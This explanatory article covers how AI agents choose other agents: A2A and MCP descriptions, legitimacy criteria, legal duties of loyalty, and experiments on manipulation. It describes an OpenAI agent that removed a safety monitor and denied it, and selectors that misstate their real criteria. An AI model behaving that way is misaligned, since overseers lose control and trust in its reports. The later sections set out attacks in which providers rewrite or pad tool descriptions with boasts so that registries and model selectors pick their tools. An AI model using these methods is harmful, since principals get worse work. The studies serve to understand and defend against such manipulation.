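# How AI agents choose other AI agents: fair criteria, false claims and honest reporting

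## How AI agents choose other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software such as a search engine or a database. It can also hand part of the work to another agent, which has its own language model. In many systems, an agent also chooses which agent gets that work, relying largely on descriptions written by the other agents' makers.

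When a lawyer asks an agent to review a supply contract, the lawyer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If the agent divides the review among other agents, it is an orchestrator and they are its subagents. The agent acts as a selector while it screens, ranks or picks candidates, which may be agents, bare models or tools. A candidate's provider is the person or company that builds or runs it. Some systems leave the choice to a router, which only decides which model should handle each query, often to save money or time. A registry is a directory of agents or tools that a selector can search.

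An orchestrator may use an existing agent that somebody else runs, or it may create one on the spot. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, the orchestrator creates each subagent by choosing its role, model, tools and context, meaning the text the subagent starts from. Current agents work well in this kind of hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals.

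### The Contract Net

Programs were handing each other work long before language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers, or nodes, that share out a problem by negotiation, and demonstrated it on a distributed sensing task. Nodes with work waiting had to be matched with idle nodes suited to it, which Smith called the connection problem. A node with a task to give away, the manager, announces it. Nodes that could do the task reply with bids containing the information the manager needs to compare them. The manager awards the task to one bidder, the contractor, which does the work and reports the result. The contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, so a node can be both a contractor and a manager.

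The scheme has no defence against a node that exaggerates, and it hardly needed one in its original setting. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defined that setting as the cooperative solution of problems by a loosely coupled collection of problem solvers. Nodes working on the same problem gain nothing by winning a task they will do badly. The scheme therefore in effect assumes that bidders are truthful, although they might still be mistaken.

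### Two protocols for advertising agents

Today's agents mostly choose other agents from written descriptions rather than bids. The provider writes the description once, before any particular task exists, and selectors read it later. Two open protocols set the format for these descriptions. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools or data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) handles communication between independent agents. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both since August 2026.

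MCP's current version is named after its release date, 2026-07-28. The project's announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). An application learns what a server offers by requesting its list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and an input schema, which sets out the arguments a call must contain. The sample entry in the Model Context Protocol specification is a weather tool described as "Get current weather information for a location". Entries can carry annotations about how the tool behaves. The June 2025 specification, in a copy hosted by Glama, requires applications to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

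A2A is newer. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed that version for a November update. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed place on the provider's website. The table compares the card's fields, as listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, with what a selector might want to know.

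| What a selector might want to know | Field in an A2A 1.0 card |
|---|---|
| What the agent does | Description, plus a list of skills, each with a name, a description and keywords (required) |
| How to call it | Network addresses, input and output formats (required); login methods (optional) |
| Who runs it | Provider's name and website (optional) |
| Which release it is | Version, as text that the provider sets (required) |
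| Whether anyone has altered the card | Digital signature (optional) |
| How often it succeeds | None |
| Which inputs it handles badly | None |
| What tests support the claim | None |
| When the claim expires | None |

A listed skill is a capability claim, meaning a statement by a candidate or its provider of what the candidate can do. Google Cloud describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for how likely. Providers can also sign false cards, so a signature doesn't show that a claim is true. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) finds the same gaps in MCP's tool entries and compares such a listing to a single bit, which records only whether a skill is present. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical cards. Providers could add a success rate through the card's extension mechanism, but the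 core protocol would give selectors no reason to expect one or to believe it.

The protocol is stricter about technical features than about skills. If a card does not list push notifications, for instance, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error. Ghumare calls this part of the card "a promise, not a wish list". Selectors read the skills when they decide where to send work, so Ghumare tells developers that the example prompts under each skill are closer to product copy than to documentation.

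Adoption is still uneven. APIs.io's directory, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, counted 421 providers with cards and 2,667 published skills, but graded only 258 of the 421 as conforming to the 1.0 specification.

### One choice, step by step

Mittal uses a contract review as a worked example of how these pieces work together. In it, a planning agent has a capable model and a budget, and aims to delegate some of the work.

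The planner first splits the job, perhaps into each side's obligations, the indemnification clauses (in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses) and the cross-references between clauses. Each part needs a short description to serve as the search query. A vague description can send the work to the wrong kind of agent, even if every agent is honest.

The planner then searches for an agent. It may already have a fixed list from its configuration, or it may query a registry during the task; *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, covers both. The registry compares "summarise indemnification clauses" with the descriptions it holds and returns a short list, because the full specifications of thousands of tools would not fit comfortably into a model's prompt. This narrowing can exclude a good agent with a poor description before the selector sees it. Each registry decides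 how to match requests with agents. In 2025, A2A's *Agent discovery* noted that the protocol defined no standard interface for registries.

The selector then ranks the short list and picks one candidate. In the simplest systems, the planner's own language model makes this choice based on the candidates' descriptions. Other systems use a separate model to score each candidate.

Last, the planner hands over the work. It logs in by one of the methods on the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. Here it sends the contract, and a bigger job might also need access to the lawyer's document store. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the planner does not learn which model the agent runs, which tools it uses or what it plans. The planner gets only a task number and a series of states such as "working" or "completed", and the agent that did the work reports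 "completed" itself.

In Mittal's example, the hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't keep track of which party indemnifies which. It returns a tidy but wrong summary without an error message or delay, and the planner pastes it into the final review. If the planner had noticed the mistake, it could have hired another agent, but the first one would already have received the contract.

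### Ranking agents as a recommendation problem

*AgentSelect* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the ranking step as a recommendation problem, similar to suggesting products in an online shop. It assumes no customer history, so the query is the only information about what is needed. It describes an agent A as a pair, its model M and its set of tools T. For a query Q, the recommender computes a score s(Q, A), which estimates how useful agent A would be, and returns the k agents with the highest scores. The comparison leaves out prompts, memory settings and similar details because they vary between software frameworks and are often missing from the sources.

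To train and test such recommenders, Shi and colleagues built a dataset of 111,179 queries, 107,721 agents and 251,103 records that each pair a query with a suitable agent, drawn from more than 40 sources. A group of 231 agents that consist of a model without tools accounts for 46% of the records, or roughly 500 per agent, while the 59,541 agents that combine a model with tools have about one each. With so few records per agent, methods that rely on an agent's popularity become fragile, and the researchers find that a recommender has to match the content of the query with that of the agent's profile. They also report that a model trained on their data improved recommendations on MuleRun, a public marketplace whose agents it had not seen.

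An agent without tools counts as "suitable" for a query if it ranks among the ten best on a leaderboard for that query, which is real evidence of performance. For the combined agents, the researchers built configurations that looked likely to fit each query and counted them as suitable for that reason. A recommender trained on those records learns which profiles look right for a job. That is useful for drawing up a short list, but it is weaker evidence that the top-ranked agent will get the indemnification clauses right. When an agent is new and has no record, the recommender can use only its profile.

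### How errors add up along a chain

A single bad pick may be tolerable. Chains of them are worse, and chains form easily, because a subagent can delegate too. Mittal extends the contract example so that the planner hires agent A to extract obligations, A passes the clause summaries to B, and B calls C to resolve cross-references. Suppose each of the three is right 85% of the time, all three must be right for the review to be right, and nobody checks the work in between. If their failures are independent, the chances multiply:

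0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

A chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, gives a correct review about 61% of the time. A chain of ten would do so about 20% of the time. If one of the three agents is right only half the time, the figure falls from 61% to 36%. For the chain of three to give a correct review 85% of the time, each agent would have to be right nearly 95% of the time.

The 61% figure assumes that the agents fail independently. The chain is right 85% of the time if all three agents fail on exactly the same contracts, but only 55% of the time if no two ever fail on the same contract. As Mittal points out, agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes the chain somewhat more reliable than 61%. It also makes asking a second agent for its opinion a poor remedy, since that agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

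The planner in this example chose only A. It never saw a card for B or C, and the lawyer may not know they exist.

### Closed and open pools

How much can go wrong depends on who can be a candidate. In a closed pool, one developer has chosen the members and can test them before use, whereas strangers can join an open pool. In Mittal's model of an open network, any party may publish or call an agent, and the caller sees only the agent's advertisement and responses.

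*SwarmBench* uses a closed pool. Gao and colleagues gave the orchestrator a fixed set of models to build subagents from, and barred it from using tools or answering by itself, so it had to delegate. They also gave it a description of each model, written from public information. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged about 50 points over eight tasks, against 24 for the best of the pool's models working alone. On one of the tasks meant to test delegation, finding the root cause of a software failure, GPT-5.4 scored only 10. The scores depend on how well the orchestrator split the work, picked models and merged their results, so they can't be used to measure how much a wrong pick lowered performance.

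Nobody in that pool stood to gain from a flattering description. Closed pools still have problems. The selector may respond to wording or a familiar brand name, or show self-preference, a tendency to favour candidates from its own model family or vendor. A description can be wrong by honest mistake, or go out of date when a provider updates the model behind it. But the developer can test for all of these problems, because the pool's members are known and stay the same for long enough.

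An open pool has these problems too, and it adds candidates whose providers profit from being picked. Those providers have a motive to overclaim, which means claiming more ability than the candidate has, and to manipulate descriptions to suit the selector. If selectors cannot tell good candidates from bad, a provider that spends money on reliability earns nothing extra for it, which is the "lemons" problem in Mittal's title. Selection pressure also makes whatever gets candidates chosen more common among them, whether or not it helps them do the work well. People keep such markets tolerable with reputations, courts and long memories, but agents, as Anthropic puts it, "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

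Many real systems fall between the two. A company may keep a catalogue of approved agents, which makes the first choice closed. But unless the company also controls which other agents they may call, an approved agent can still pass the contract to one the company doesn't know.

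## Which grounds for choosing an agent are legitimate

Suppose the planner hires an agent to summarise the lawyer's indemnification clauses because that agent's provider pays a commission to the planner's vendor. Even if the summary is excellent, the lawyer has a complaint, because the planner would have hired the same agent if it had been mediocre. The legitimacy of a ground for choosing therefore doesn't depend on how the choice turns out, and a careful selector with good reasons will sometimes hire an agent that does poor work.

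A criterion is any feature of a candidate that moves it up or down the ranking. Nobody has to have written it down. If a selector tends to rank confident descriptions higher, confidence is one of its criteria, even if it never mentions confidence when someone asks for its reasons. A criterion is legitimate for a given task if it meets four conditions:

- Using it serves the principal's aims.
- The principal would accept it on learning of it.
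- The selector has evidence that the candidate meets it.
- Using it wrongs no one else.

The selector owes most of its duties in choosing an agent to the principal, who set the task and bears the consequences of a bad choice. It owes providers less. A provider has no right to the job and isn't wronged just by losing it to a worse rival, but it can expect the selector to follow any rules it has announced and to say nothing false about the provider's products. People outside the deal, such as the supplier on the other side of the lawyer's contract, can expect the selector not to hire an agent to wrong them.

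### The argument and its weak points

The argument rests on the selector acting for a principal, but a selector may have several. A developer builds the application, a user types the request, and a model company sets limits on both. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. This order determines which instruction a model follows, but not whether the person overruled should be told. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the Spec treats obedience as correct. That seems right, because customers know whom a shop's assistant works for. But if the lawyer reasonably believes that the planner chooses on the lawyer's behalf, a hidden instruction to favour one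 vendor's agents breaks the understanding on which the lawyer handed over the work.

A selector acting for a principal should use criteria that serve the principal's aims, but principals rarely state those aims precisely enough to settle the choice. Suppose a lawyer needs documents summarized. Agent A gets 90% of summaries right and charges $3 per summary, B gets 85% right and charges $4, and C gets 95% right and charges $9. A is more accurate and cheaper than B, which rules B out. The choice between A and C depends on what a wrong summary costs the lawyer. C charges $6 more for a chance of success that is five points higher, so it is worth the extra money only if a mistake costs more than $6 ÷ 0.05 = $120. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand out work, calls for a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning one that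 no other available option dominates. Which Pareto-optimal option is best depends on the delegator's preferences. If the lawyer's aims are vague, the selector therefore has reason to ask about price and accuracy, but not to consider things the lawyer has no interest in, such as the vendor's revenue.

A criterion can serve the principal's aims and still be one the principal would reject, so acceptance is a separate condition. For instance, preferring agents that keep a copy of every contract might save money, but the lawyer would reject it. The planner can only predict what the lawyer would accept, though, and it could persuade itself that the lawyer would agree to almost anything. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec's October 2026 edition that addresses this danger by allowing a model to help users reflect, but not to treat its forecast of their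 decision as a decision they have already made. It is therefore sensible to use the acceptance condition only as a veto. The planner should drop a criterion if it expects the lawyer to object, but expecting agreement gives it no new permission, and when a lot is at stake it should ask.

A harder problem is that a selector may be wrong about its own criteria. Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match its internal state. A planner could report that it chose on accuracy when it actually chose on brand name, and the lawyer would then be accepting a criterion that the planner isn't using. Developers can test for this by changing only the brand name and checking whether the ranking changes, instead of relying on the selector's explanation.

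The standard of evidence for choosing an agent should rise with the stakes, and an agent should get more access as the evidence for it improves. Vetting an agent for a job worth two cents isn't worthwhile, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor", below which a delegator skips the elaborate procedures. A more serious problem is that agent cards carry no success rates or test results, so a strict reading of the evidence condition would make nearly every choice from an open registry illegitimate. A planner that has only a card to go on can try the agent on a clause from a public template, but it shouldn't send the client's contract.

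Declining to hire an agent that would wrong outsiders is far from enforcement. Someone might still deny that the selector owes outsiders anything, since an assistant that polices the world on its own authority is unappealing and the 2025 Model Spec bars models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality. But the selector doesn't report anyone or sabotage anything. It only refuses to bring about through someone else what it may not do itself. The October 2026 additions listed by Mowshowitz include a note that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating. The condition also covers only wrongs, which are narrower than harms. For example, a provider that loses business to a better agent is worse off but has not been wronged.

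### DeepMind's criteria

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, starts with the obvious criteria of matching skills, enough time and resources, and an acceptable price. It calls for delegators to check skills against digital certificates instead of taking the candidate's word. It also calls for information that changes too quickly to put on an agent card, such as how busy the candidate is, how full its context is and which other agents it is passing work to. With that last item, the planner in the contract example would have known about B and C. Privacy also matters, because giving an agent the full background of a task often improves its work but exposes more of the client's affairs.

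How much each criterion matters depends on the task, as the paper's examples show.

| Feature of the task | What it means for the choice |
|---|---|
| The result is hard to verify | Choose a candidate that merits high trust, or pay for close oversight |
| The effects are irreversible | Set stricter limits on authority and liability |
| The work needs sensitive background | Keep it from less trusted agents, which can take the parts that need no background |
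| Success is a matter of taste | Expect several rounds of human feedback |
| The job is small, predictable and quick | Do it directly, since vetting could cost more than the job is worth |

Tomašev and colleagues would also protect the agent that gets the job. The contract should compensate it if the delegator cancels, and should allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. These protections go beyond fair ranking, since they cover how a selector treats an agent after hiring it rather than which agent it hires. The framework is only a proposal, so it is not yet known whether delegators that follow it choose better.

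*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier DeepMind paper on whole markets of agents, cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A lawyer with a weak planner could therefore keep losing the best agents to richer firms, even if every selector used legitimate criteria. The paper considers auctions as one remedy. In its example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One pays the other in a virtual currency to give way, and the assistant that gives way can later spend the currency on something its own user cares about more. Auctions could also allocate a popular agent's time, but they would be fair only if the users started with comparable budgets.

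The paper also warns of harm to people who never dealt with an agent. Automated trading is a leading explanation for the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and a market of agents with open links to the human economy could pass similar shocks on to it. A single planner can't foresee such a shock or prevent it by choosing agents well. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about the links, which result from many people's choices and are not controlled by any single actor. Such risks call for rules on the market as a whole.

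### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition has five core values, and faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the other four. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

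Several rules in the 2025 edition apply directly to choosing an agent. A model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other model provider as a goal of its own. Before it calls a tool, it should consider how far it can trust the tool and whoever is at the other end. It may create subagents only with authorisation, and it must make sure that everyone further down the chain keeps to the same limits and stops when told to. Text returned by a tool has no authority over the model by default, and this would include the words "always choose this agent" in an agent card.

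Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them philosophically and practically similar, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. But users can now override the duty to control side effects, which used to be a fixed rule. This matters for delegation because the 2025 edition counted handing work to a subagent as a side effect, so a user may now have more room to approve a risky subagent.

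These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin reports that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A principal therefore can't learn from the Spec how a selector actually chooses.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Other AI systems can occupy these roles. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and should treat what they send back as information, not orders. Claude should be courteous but guarded with agents that are not its principals, and need not follow their instructions. The constitution's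 test for messages between agents is whether the human principals would approve of them if they fully understood them. This is close to the acceptance condition, but applies to what agents write to each other instead of how they choose each other. Claude should also give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice, apart from considering harm that its own conduct might cause the company. It would follow that Claude shouldn't hire another Claude to help Anthropic's sales.

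### The duty of loyalty

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. The agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work unless the principal consents. Consent counts only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts.

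English law can be strict about this. In FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners (2014), a consultant had negotiated the €211.5 million purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of buyers. The seller paid the consultant a €10 million commission, which the consultant did not properly disclose to the buyers. The UK Supreme Court decided that the consultant held the commission on trust for the buyers, so the money was theirs. They did not have to show that they had overpaid for the hotel. Similarly, the lawyer at the start of this section has a complaint even though the summary was excellent.

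The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI selector itself owes nobody loyalty. People who already have duties of loyalty keep them when they use one. The lawyer remains answerable to the client for the planner's choices, and a broker can't escape its obligations by automating them. Companies that sell general-purpose selectors normally deal with users under terms of service, and it is unsettled whether courts would find a duty of loyalty in that relationship.

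### European rules on ranking

European Union law addresses this mainly from the providers' side. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act (2022) forbids gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the European Commission designates, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

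The Act's wording fits AI selectors well. It covers virtual assistants, defined as software that processes tasks or questions and gives access to other services on that basis. Its definition of ranking applies even if the software presents only one result. But the ban binds a gatekeeper only in the services for which the Commission has designated it, and by the end of 2025 the Commission had designated no virtual assistant. A selector inside a designated search engine might still come under the Act. It is unclear whether an orchestrator "ranks" a subagent that it calls in the background, since the user may never see an offer from that subagent.

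Regulation 2019/1150, on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms, extends to smaller companies and requires less of them. A platform must list the main parameters that determine its ranking and explain their relative importance. It must also disclose whether businesses can pay for a better position and describe any advantages it gives its own products. It may keep giving those advantages and need not reveal its algorithm. The regulation applies to platforms on which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, so it would not cover a marketplace that sells contract-review agents to law firms. It would probably cover a consumer marketplace that used a language model to rank products, though the operator might struggle to identify the main parameters. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

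These laws suggest that the more principals a selector serves, the stronger the providers' claim to an even-handed ranking. A law firm may choose agents by any lawful standard, and a provider it rejects can go elsewhere, but a provider that a dominant platform rejects may have nowhere else to go.

### Hard cases

Choosing a candidate from the selector's own family is legitimate if the two really do work better together and the lawyer gets a better review as a result. Two models from one vendor may share formats, or one may write instructions that the other follows more reliably. The real criterion is the better review, and the family name is only a rough guide to it. Someone other than the selector should grade the evidence, to guard against self-preference, and there has to be enough of it. If the same-family pair got 90 reviews out of 100 right and a mixed pair got 87, the difference could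 easily be chance. Each pair would have to do about 900 reviews before a difference of three percentage points could be clearly distinguished from chance.

Shared blind spots may still make a related agent the wrong choice for checking the work, and Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about markets that send work to too few kinds of agent. The related agent's advantage may also exist only because the vendor withholds its formats from rivals. In that case, the rivals have a grievance against the vendor, but the planner still owes the lawyer the better review.

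A paid listing raises no problem for the planner if the registry charges every provider the same modest fee. If the registry sells the top places, the planner can still search it, so long as it doesn't treat position as evidence of quality. A payment to the planner's own vendor in return for hires is like the hotel commission, and is acceptable only if the lawyer knows about it and agrees, perhaps in exchange for a free planner. Even then, the planner may not present the sponsored agent as the best one without evidence that it is.

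In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from a free plan, and a good answer points out that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI later described the underlying rule as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The rule doesn't obviously stop a developer from instructing a model to favour agents that pay the developer, so disclosure is still needed.

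Suppose an agent collects suppliers' prices at a tenth of the usual cost by logging in to accounts it has no right to use. Hiring it would save the principal money, and an unscrupulous principal would agree to it, but it would wrong the suppliers, and the principal can't consent for them. In practice, the selecting agent sees the low price but not the reason for it. A low price is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since an agent that runs on a small model is also cheap. The selecting agent can ask how the candidate gets its data, investigate further when the possible harm is serious, and tell the principal why it rejected a cheaper candidate.

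A selector should not penalise an agent for refusing improper requests. Suppose it ranks agents by the share of requests they complete, and one agent has completed 97 out of 100 while another has completed all 100. If the three missing jobs were requests to backdate documents, the first agent was right to refuse them, but it ranks lower because it was honest. A principal may still hold refusals of proper requests against a candidate, so the selector has to look at what the agent turned down. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in a long chain of delegation, agents that comply with anything short of a clear violation let small misunderstandings and harms pass down the line, so an agent should be able to recognise a doubtful request and challenge it.

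Ease of checking is a legitimate criterion in its own right, because it can make a less accurate agent the better choice. Suppose a lawyer is choosing between two agents to do reviews. The first is right 95% of the time, but nobody can check its work. The second is right only 85% of the time, but it cites the clause behind every statement, so a check catches nine out of ten of its mistakes. The first agent leaves an undetected error in 5% of reviews and the second in 1.5%. If the two charge the same, each check costs $2 and each repair costs $20, then checking and repairing the second agent's work adds $2 + 0.135 × $20 = $4.70 to the average review. The second agent is the better choice if an undetected error costs the lawyer more than $4.70 ÷ 0.035, or about $134. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose that delegators keep splitting a job until someone can verify every piece.

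A selector can give a newcomer work in order to assess it, even though it expects the newcomer to do worse today than the usual agent. Suppose the usual agent is right 85% of the time. The newcomer has a 30% chance of being excellent (right 95% of the time) and a 70% chance of being poor (right 60% of the time), which averages 70.5%. Over ten trial jobs, the lawyer would get about 1.45 fewer correct reviews on average. If the trial shows whether the newcomer is excellent or poor, each later job gains an average of 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 correct reviews, which makes up for the loss after about 48 further jobs.

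A firm with hundreds of contracts has a good reason of its own to try newcomers. When a person has just one contract, a trial would benefit only the market or later customers, so the selector should ask that person first. The selector can also make the trial less risky by starting newcomers on easy work under supervision. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar limits, such as caps on transaction value, for any agent that has not yet earned trust.

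A planner might favour another AI for that AI's sake, sending it work to keep it in use or because the two run on the same model. This doesn't serve the lawyer's aims, and the lawyer would presumably object. It would also break the 2025 Model Spec's rule against pursuing goals beyond those that follow from a model's instructions.

The case would be harder if AI systems had interests that mattered morally, because the condition against wronging others would then protect candidates as well as people. Even so, passing over a human applicant for a job does not usually wrong them, and it is hard to see why it would wrong an AI. A principal who cares about the welfare of AI systems can tell the selector to give it weight, and a selector that thinks the principal has overlooked it can say so. The selector has no grounds in either case to favour the other system in secret.

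## How wording and brand names sway the choice

Even a planner meant to use only legitimate criteria must judge candidates mostly from text written by their providers. This text affects both which candidates the registry shortlists and which of those the planner's language model picks, and neither step involves observing the candidates at work.

### Matching a request to a description

Registries commonly search by meaning. An embedding model, which is a neural network made for this purpose, turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The registry stores a vector for every description, computes one for each request, and ranks the descriptions by the cosine of the angle between the two:

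s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the request's vector and d is the description's. The top line multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors had only three entries, measuring how much a text is about contracts, summarising and translation. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, most without such a plain meaning.) The lawyer's request to summarise indemnification clauses gets (3, 4, 0). Agent A summarises and translates contracts, and its honest description gets (4, 2, 4). Agent B's description closely follows the wording of typical requests and gets (4, 3, 0).

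A: (12 + 8 + 0) / (5 × 6) ≈ 0.67

B: (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

B ranks first. If A were right 95% of the time and B 60%, the scores would not change, because the formula doesn't include accuracy. A even loses points for being able to translate, which the lawyer didn't ask for. Similarity is good at keeping weather tools off the lawyer's short list, but it can't distinguish between two agents that both claim to summarise contracts.

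*Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one provider could exploit this. The test used the descriptions of 527 real tools, all treated as honest, and added one agent with a deceptive description. A language model had repeatedly rewritten that description to bring it closer to the requests expected in one field. The requests were 900 exam questions from nine fields. With an embedding model named BGE, the added agent came first for 98% of the algebra questions, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance.

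The table shows how often the added agent came first on average over the nine fields, alongside two cruder ways of writing its description.

| Search method | Optimised description | Stuffed with keywords | Exaggerated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (counts matching words, uses no vectors) | 68.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| E5 | 50.2% | 26.2% | 11.1% |
| BGE | 68.0% | 58.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 67.1% | 30.7% | 31.1% |
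| BCE | 75.3% | 38.9% | 38.7% |

Plain boasting was the least effective of the three approaches with four of the five search methods, which makes sense if they rank results by how closely they match the request rather than how confident they sound. The older word-counting method was no safer than most of the embedding models.

The deception may have been easier because the pool held everyday tools, such as chart makers, whose descriptions wouldn't closely match an algebra problem. A registry with fifty algebra tutors would give the deceptive agent more competition. He and colleagues tested no defence, and they measured only the ranking, so they don't show how often a language model would have picked the agent from the short list.

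### When a language model reads the list

The planner's model makes its choice by writing out a call to one candidate. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, describe what a manipulative provider is trying to raise as a probability:

P(call to t | instructions, all listings, request)

The model bases its choice entirely on text, and each tool's provider controls some of that text. The model may have learned from human writing that "widely trusted" often goes with good products, but it can't check whether that is true here. Even a careful reader would struggle, since a provider can change the description without changing the tool.

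Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested the effect of wording by giving models two identical tools and editing the description of only one. They used 258 requests and showed each pair in both orders. One edit added the claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be used whenever possible. With that edit, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the unedited one in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8. When the researchers combined several edits, including claims of popularity, a longer text and a usage example, the ratio rose to 12.2 for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

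These ratios compare the edited tool's use with its rival's, not with its own use before the edit. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used each tool in about 47% of cases, averaged over the two orders. The added sentence therefore raised the edited tool's use by about two thirds and cut the rival's by more than three quarters.

Models differed in what swayed them. A claim that the tool was actively maintained led GPT-4.1 to use it 4.3 times as much as its rival, but Qwen only 1.8 times as much. The researchers later tested ten models, and o4-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering, was the most sensitive to the boastful sentence. It used tools with that sentence 17 times as much as their competitors. More reasoning evidently doesn't protect a selector that has only the provider's text to reason about.

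Sneh and colleagues automated the editing. A language model rewrote a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using feedback after each round on how often the selector had picked the tool. The tool competed with four similar ones, so its fair share was 20%. Its average share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's model, but only to 34% with Llama 3.1, the most resistant. However, adding a fixed block of boasts to the end of the description worked better than the automated rewriting with five of the six models.

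In both experiments the competing tools did much the same job, so the user lost little when wording decided the choice. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise could also get a worse tool picked. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two listings built from the same blocks of text. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Four kinds of uncheckable praise, used together, raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. In subject areas that Wang had set aside until the end, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A checkable detail, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, added 28 points with nano, about the same as a single superlative.

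Wang then added praise to tools that couldn't do the job. If a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, however much praise it had. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, nano picked it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, and mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. For an email to 120 people, it chose a tool limited to three recipients in none of the trials without praise and in 20% with it. Praise seems to do the most harm when the tools are already hard to compare, for instance because the units differ.

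By analogy, the planner with an English contract would rarely hire an agent that plainly handles only French law, but it might hire a well-praised one that can read only the first twenty pages. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, and mini's 21% comes from just two applications. Still, this is more troubling than a preference between twins, because the selector had the facts it needed and chose wrongly.

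### Order and speed

Position in the list can matter as much as wording. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools with identical descriptions, it used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B mostly used only the first, and never used the second without making a mistake. Wang found that both GPT-5.4 models favoured the first place by about 72 points. In an exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

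Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured order and preference for particular services separately. They chose ten kinds of job, found five interchangeable services for each, and gave seven models 100 requests per job. Each request ran five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once. The measure of bias compares each service's share of picks, Pᵢ, with the equal share 1/K that each of K services would get from an unbiased selector:

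δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

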